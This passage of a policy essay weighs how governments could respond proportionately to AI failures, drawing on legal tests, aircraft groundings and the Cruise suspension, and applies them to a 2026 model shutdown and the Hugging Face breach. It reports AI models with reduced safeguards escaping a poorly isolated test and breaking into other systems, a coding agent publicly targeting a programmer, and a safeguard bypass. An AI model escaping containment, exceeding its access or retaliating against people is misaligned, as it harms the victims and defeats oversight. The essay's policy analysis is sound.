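Rules on use also have to distinguish attackers from defenders, which was hard for Fable 5's safeguards too. When Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's models, American AI services refused some of its requests because they looked like preparations for an attack. Its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own servers. A ban on using AI to find security flaws would have hindered the victim as well as the intruder. A better rule would ban breaking into systems without permission, which would leave Hugging Face free to examine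 its own. Sanders and Casar's summary makes this distinction with the phrase "unauthorized cyberattacks", but it uses the phrase to describe the new agency's work, not to define superintelligence.

Someone who thinks that building a superintelligent system is dangerous in itself would find any rule on its use insufficient, because the harm could begin before anyone has chosen a use for it.

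## What makes a response to an AI failure proportionate

Courts often have to decide whether a government restriction goes too far, and their method is also useful for judging responses to AI failures. It tests one measure at a time against a stated aim, so people can make some progress with it before they agree on how dangerous AI is.

### The legal test

British judges ask four questions about a measure that limits someone's rights. Lord Reed, a Supreme Court judge, set them out in 2013, building on a Canadian judgment of 1986, as UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains:

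1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the measure's benefits outweigh its effects on the people it restricts?

A milder measure counts as an alternative only if it would work nearly as well. By 1988, American regulators could fairly say that the milder measure for lawn darts had failed.

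Lord Reed was ruling on an order that resembles the American shutdown of June 2026. In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the whole financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The order took effect at once, and the bank had no warning. The UK Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The majority held that singling out one bank was arbitrary, because the risk came with banking in general and comparable banks posed it too. The court also held, by six to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank respond first, since doing so was practical and would not have defeated the order's purpose.

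Lord Reed dissented on both points. The four dissenters on the first point thought that ministers deserved wide discretion over nuclear proliferation and had good reasons for not including every Iranian bank. Judges can therefore ask the same questions and reach different answers. In a later case, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*, the majority accepted that an aim of vital national importance may justify measures that advance it less directly. A dissenting judge suggested that judges who defer to the government's view of a fair balance are "abdicating their responsibility". An AI emergency would raise the same dispute, because the government would probably hold secret evidence and ask the court to trust it.

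American courts apply a related idea, narrow tailoring, mainly in cases about certain constitutional rights. They would not use the four questions to decide a lawsuit over an American AI order, but the questions are still a good way to judge the order.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Officials facing a new hazard have to act before most of the facts are known. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows precautionary measures when scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Under its guidance, officials should compare the drawbacks of acting with those of doing nothing, treat similar cases alike, and consider milder options such as tighter controls. The Commission warned against aiming for zero risk, but accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible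 response.

The Commission also wanted such measures to be provisional, though this did not mean they should expire on a set date. A restriction stays in force while the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high. Meanwhile, research continues and officials review the measure as results arrive. They can sometimes require the producer to supply the evidence.

A restriction meant to last until more evidence is available could last indefinitely if nobody does the research. The Commission wrote that governments should not be able to use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays, but guidance cannot force them to act quickly. Officials who suspend an AI model should therefore let researchers keep testing it under controlled conditions, because otherwise the evidence they need may never be produced.

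### How regulators ground aircraft

Aviation regulators have decades of practice with provisional restrictions. On 25 May 1979, an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago, and the crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. According to the NTSB's accident report (1979), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began by telling airlines on 28 May to inspect the pylons, the structures that attach the engines to the wings. It extended the inspections the next day and again on 4 June.

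Investigators first suspected a broken bolt, which NTSB's *A-79-41* (1979) described in an urgent call to inspect every DC-10. Then they began to suspect the maintenance. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that some airlines had saved time by removing the engine and pylon in one piece with a forklift, although the manufacturer recommended removing them separately. Inspectors kept finding cracks, and an FAA audit suggested that the pylon might not meet certification rules. On 6 June the FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate until it could establish that the aircraft met those rules.

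The DC-10 suspension grounded 138 aircraft at eight American airlines for 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. Other wide-body jets kept flying while airlines inspected them for similar problems. By 27 June, inspectors had checked 151 of the 212 Boeing 747s, L-1011s and A300s and found faults in seven, all of them minor (FAA's *Widebodies Passing Inspections* (1979)). The FAA therefore had evidence for limiting the grounding to the DC-10.

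When the DC-10 returned to service on 13 July, the FAA's conditions matched what investigators had found. An aircraft became unairworthy if mechanics installed an engine and pylon as a single unit. Airlines had to repeat some inspections every 100 flying hours and others at intervals of up to 3,000, and check the pylons again after a hard landing or severe turbulence. They also had to improve the stall warning, which had not activated in the Chicago crash.

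The process of grounding the DC-10 had faults. The FAA at first opposed a grounding, and a passengers' association went to court to demand one. In July a judge ordered the FAA to end the suspension within 48 hours unless it won an appeal. An FAA lawyer replied that a separate order would keep the planes on the ground anyway, according to The Press' *Blow to DC10 hopes* (1979). The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981) that the FAA had no authority to ground foreign airlines' DC-10s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban* explains that a country could close its airspace when conditions on the ground made it dangerous for all aircraft, but not because it doubted the airworthiness of particular foreign planes.

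The FAA's first response to the Boeing 737 MAX's design flaw was too mild. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told airlines to give pilots clearer instructions. Its analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed, but the planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other regulators.

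Older 737s, which did not have that software, stayed in service. Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities investigated the crashes with help from the NTSB. The FAA lifted the grounding after 20 months, in November 2020, on condition that airlines trained their pilots in simulators and installed software that compared readings from two sensors.

Regulators can also widen a grounding once they know what different aircraft have in common. In November 2025, after an engine and pylon came off an MD-11 in a fatal crash, the FAA grounded that model and then the DC-10 and MD-10 because they had similar pylons (AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*). The extension affected only eight more aircraft in recent use, according to Flightradar24's *FAA expands emergency airworthiness directive to DC-10s*. The FAA defined the category by the suspect part, whereas British law identifies banned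 types of dog by their appearance.

AI regulators cannot simply copy this procedure. The FAA already had certification rules and could say that the DC-10 would return to service when it met them, but governments have no agreed standard for a safe frontier model. Until they write one, a regulator who suspends a model will struggle to tell its maker what would end the suspension.

### Suspending one company's driverless cars

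In October 2023 California suspended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, instead of banning all driverless cars. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this account. The company could still test cars with a human safety driver, and its rival Waymo kept carrying passengers without one.

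A ban on all driverless cars would have failed the third question. The problems were Cruise's software, which did not recognise that a person was under the car, and the company's dealings with regulators. Neither was strong evidence against Waymo, though it would have been sensible to ask Waymo how its cars would behave in the same situation.

The suspension had no end date, but the department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for its permits again. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. High costs and lost trust probably contributed, along with the suspension. Even a narrow, provisional measure can help end a business, so officials should not treat it as harmless.

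### Four levels of remedy

In July 2026 Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology-policy organisation, proposed a similar range of options for AI. He wants Congress to create an agency that can choose among four levels of remedy:

| What the agency finds | What it could order |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round a model's safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
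| A moderate increase in what people could do with misuse | Conditional release, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and the involvement of other agencies |

The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If it received credible evidence of an acute threat, it could start a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Courts could review the result, and the government would bear the burden of proof throughout.

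Rasser expects people to doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in 72 hours, when developers test their own for months. He answers that the agency would only have to check one specific claim against its earlier review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office he would build on, has already done more than 40 evaluations. His answer is good for a model the agency has tested before, but weaker for an internal research model that no outsider has seen, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

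Rasser and the European Commission also disagree about what should happen when the evidence does not arrive in time. The Commission would keep the restriction, and Rasser would end it. His rule is better when the worst likely result is an increase in ordinary hacking, because it prevents an order from staying in force through neglect. It would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, since an agency's delay alone could let the model return. Congress could let most orders lapse but allow a court to extend the most serious ones if officials showed what evidence was missing and when they expected it.

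Rasser's scheme also needs clearer terms, because it does not define a "moderate" increase in misuse or a "high-risk" ability. In June, Anthropic described a minor bypass and the government described a cyber weapon, so they would have disagreed about which level applied.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as an emergency

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Three kinds of event would trigger a response before anyone was harmed: someone copying an AI model's weights out of the developer's control, the developer losing control of the model, and a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The idea comes from public health, where governments must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

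Other criteria cover near misses and groups of small incidents with a shared cause. Irreversibility is a separate reason to escalate, and assessors would judge it by asking whether anyone could contain the event, regain control, restore the affected systems and repair the damage to society.

The researchers tested their own criteria on ten cases they had chosen. Five met the criteria for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. The results depended heavily on judgment. For example, they say the Grok image scandal passed their severity threshold once they added up its many small harms, although it did not reach the threshold in any single category of harm. An AI coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer for rejecting its work warranted only an alert, even though they classed the case as loss of control.

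Criteria based on incidents also miss harms that build up slowly. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An emergency rule triggered by any such harm would always be in force. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises well above an agreed baseline, as banks do with fraud losses. Setting that baseline would require better data, and AI companies hold most of it.

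China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a government standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI with four levels of severity and four phases of work: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests what each phase could contain. Developers would agree in advance which safeguards each dangerous ability requires, then test for those abilities regularly. In an emergency they would restrict or suspend access to the model, and afterwards investigate without assigning blame.

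In this framework, a shutdown is one option in one phase. But the Chinese guidelines are not binding, and China's AI rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security. In practice, regulators can respond narrowly. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security fears.

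Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that would let governments obtain data from companies quickly and impose temporary limits, within boundaries set by courts. They also want developers to build the technical means to obey a narrow order, such as a "circuit breaker" that would block particular dangerous outputs without stopping the whole model, as a kill switch would. In June, Anthropic had no quick way to obey the order narrowly, so it cut off everyone.

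Companies and agencies also need to know one another's plans. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans for a set of scenarios. Each plan would specify what triggers action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside. Organisations might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The registry could reveal, for instance, that three hospitals' emergency plans all rely on the same backup AI provider. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, and companies may resist such precise commitments.

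### Staff, capture and speed

The United States could not currently run Rasser's system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost $84 million a year, which a government could afford.

Getting evidence is harder, because companies hold the logs and may hide a danger if reporting it could get their model banned. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, call the result "governance by streetlight", because officials act on whatever they learn and miss what companies conceal. Aviation deals with this partly by separating investigation from punishment. The NTSB finds causes and makes recommendations, and the FAA writes and enforces the rules. An AI investigator would need the same separation, along with a legal right to see the logs.

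A new agency could also come to serve the companies it regulates. Rasser replies that outside influence is already a problem, since the June shutdown began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary. He proposes fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, conflict-of-interest rules, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. These would help, but he goes too far when he says any such agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system. A captured agency can make people trust a dangerous product more by officially approving it. Before the MAX crashes, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft.

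Software also spreads much faster than aircraft. This partly helps the regulator when a model runs only on its maker's servers, because the company can patch or withdraw every copy within hours, while airlines have to repair planes one at a time. But once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want the government to prepare tests for these open models now. Without such tests, they expect alarmed officials either to ban the models outright or to accept whatever they can do.

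### When a broad halt is proportionate

A graduated response is useless if the first failure is irreversible. Even with ordinary accidents, waiting for proof can be deadly, as the second Boeing 737 MAX crash shows. Officials can reduce this problem by acting on test results and near misses before a disaster happens. But this works only if someone detects the danger and a measure narrower than a ban can still contain it.

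A broad halt makes sense when the whole category is dangerous or when nobody can tell which members are safe. On 11 September 2001 the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land, because nobody knew how many more had been hijacked. Grounding only the types of aircraft that had already crashed would not have helped. Commercial flights began to return two days later under new security rules.

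The balance between cost and risk can be written as a comparison with the best narrow measure. Suppose that over some period the narrow measure leaves a chance *p* of disaster and the halt leaves a smaller chance *q*. If the disaster would cost *L* and the halt costs *C* more than the narrow measure, the halt is worth it when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*.

For example, if *p* is one in 1,000, *q* is one in 5,000 and *C* is $49 billion, the halt pays off only if the disaster would cost more than about $61 trillion, roughly half of the world's yearly output. Almost no industrial accident could do that much damage, but a disaster that killed a large share of humanity would easily do more. In that case, the disagreement is mostly about *p* and *q*, which nobody can yet estimate well for advanced AI.

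To be proportionate, a halt has to lower the risk over the long run. If developers stop for six months and then resume with the same methods, they may only have postponed the disaster. If work continues in another country, the halt might lower the risk very little. A broad halt on advanced AI would be proportionate if several companies' models showed the same dangerous behaviour, the possible harm was irreversible, narrower controls could not work in time, and enough countries took part. It should also state what researchers have to establish before work can resume.

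A permanent ban also needs an argument that the activity could never be made safe enough. Sanders and Casar believe this about superintelligence. One incident cannot establish it, because an incident shows how a particular system failed, not what engineers will be able to do in 20 years.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Keeping powerful hacking tools from criminals and hostile states is an important aim, so the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 easily passes the first question.

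The restriction was only weakly connected to that aim, because it limited users by nationality and left the safeguards unchanged. If the same bypass worked on other public models, as Anthropic said, the government also singled out one company for a risk that its competitors shared, as the British Treasury did with Bank Mellat. Officials could reply, like the dissenting judges in that case, that they had a reason to start with this company, since Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous for general release.

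The order did worst on the third question, because officials could have required a patch, closer monitoring or a block on the disputed tasks. The limits on Fable 5 after its return show that a narrower restriction was technically possible. Even if Anthropic refused an earlier request for a fix, as the government says, officials could have made the fix compulsory before requiring a licence for every foreign user.

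The fourth question is hard to answer without the government's evidence or figures on customers' losses. A pause of two or three days, while independent experts checked the claim, would have been fairly easy to defend. The case for keeping the models offline weakened as the days passed without a published finding.

Rasser's deadlines might not have shortened the 18-day shutdown, since they give the agency 30 days to write its determination. The main improvement would have been the expert review in the first 72 hours. If the experts had agreed with Anthropic, the remedy would have been a patch, and customers could have kept using both models.

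### The July 2026 breach

After the Hugging Face breach, the immediate aim was to stop OpenAI's models from breaking into anyone else's systems. The most direct measure would have been to suspend OpenAI's reduced-safeguard hacking tests until outside inspectors had checked how the tests were isolated. California did something similar when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let the company keep testing with safety drivers.

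Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from the public would have been harder to justify. The model took part in the breach, but with reduced safeguards and in a badly isolated test. Withdrawing it would have cut off customers while leaving OpenAI free to run the same tests on other models. If inspectors had found that the public version also tried to break into systems without permission, the case for withdrawing it would have been much stronger.

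The next step would have been to inspect other developers, as airlines inspected other wide-body jets in 1979. Those inspections found little, but by late August 2026 several other organisations had reported serious containment failures. These reports are good evidence for industry-wide isolation rules, though not for closing the industry down.

OpenAI could have resumed its tests once it met conditions that inspectors could check. For example, an outside team would have had to try to escape the test environment and fail, and the company would have had to show that it could detect an escape within minutes instead of days. The inspectors should also have had access to the records from May and early July, because OpenAI's account of its own mistakes cannot replace an independent investigation.

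Of the bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to this, while the Kill Switch Act might not even have covered the breach. A permanent ban on superintelligence would restrict far more than is necessary to prevent another such breach. Its supporters want to prevent the loss of human control over AI, and the ban might pass the test for that larger aim. But they would need to show that narrower controls could not achieve it, and the July breach is only a small part of the evidence.

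A response can also be too weak. The White House accord gives companies more than five months after OpenAI's disclosure to hire outside auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor who finds a leaking test environment in January will have no power under it to stop the tests.
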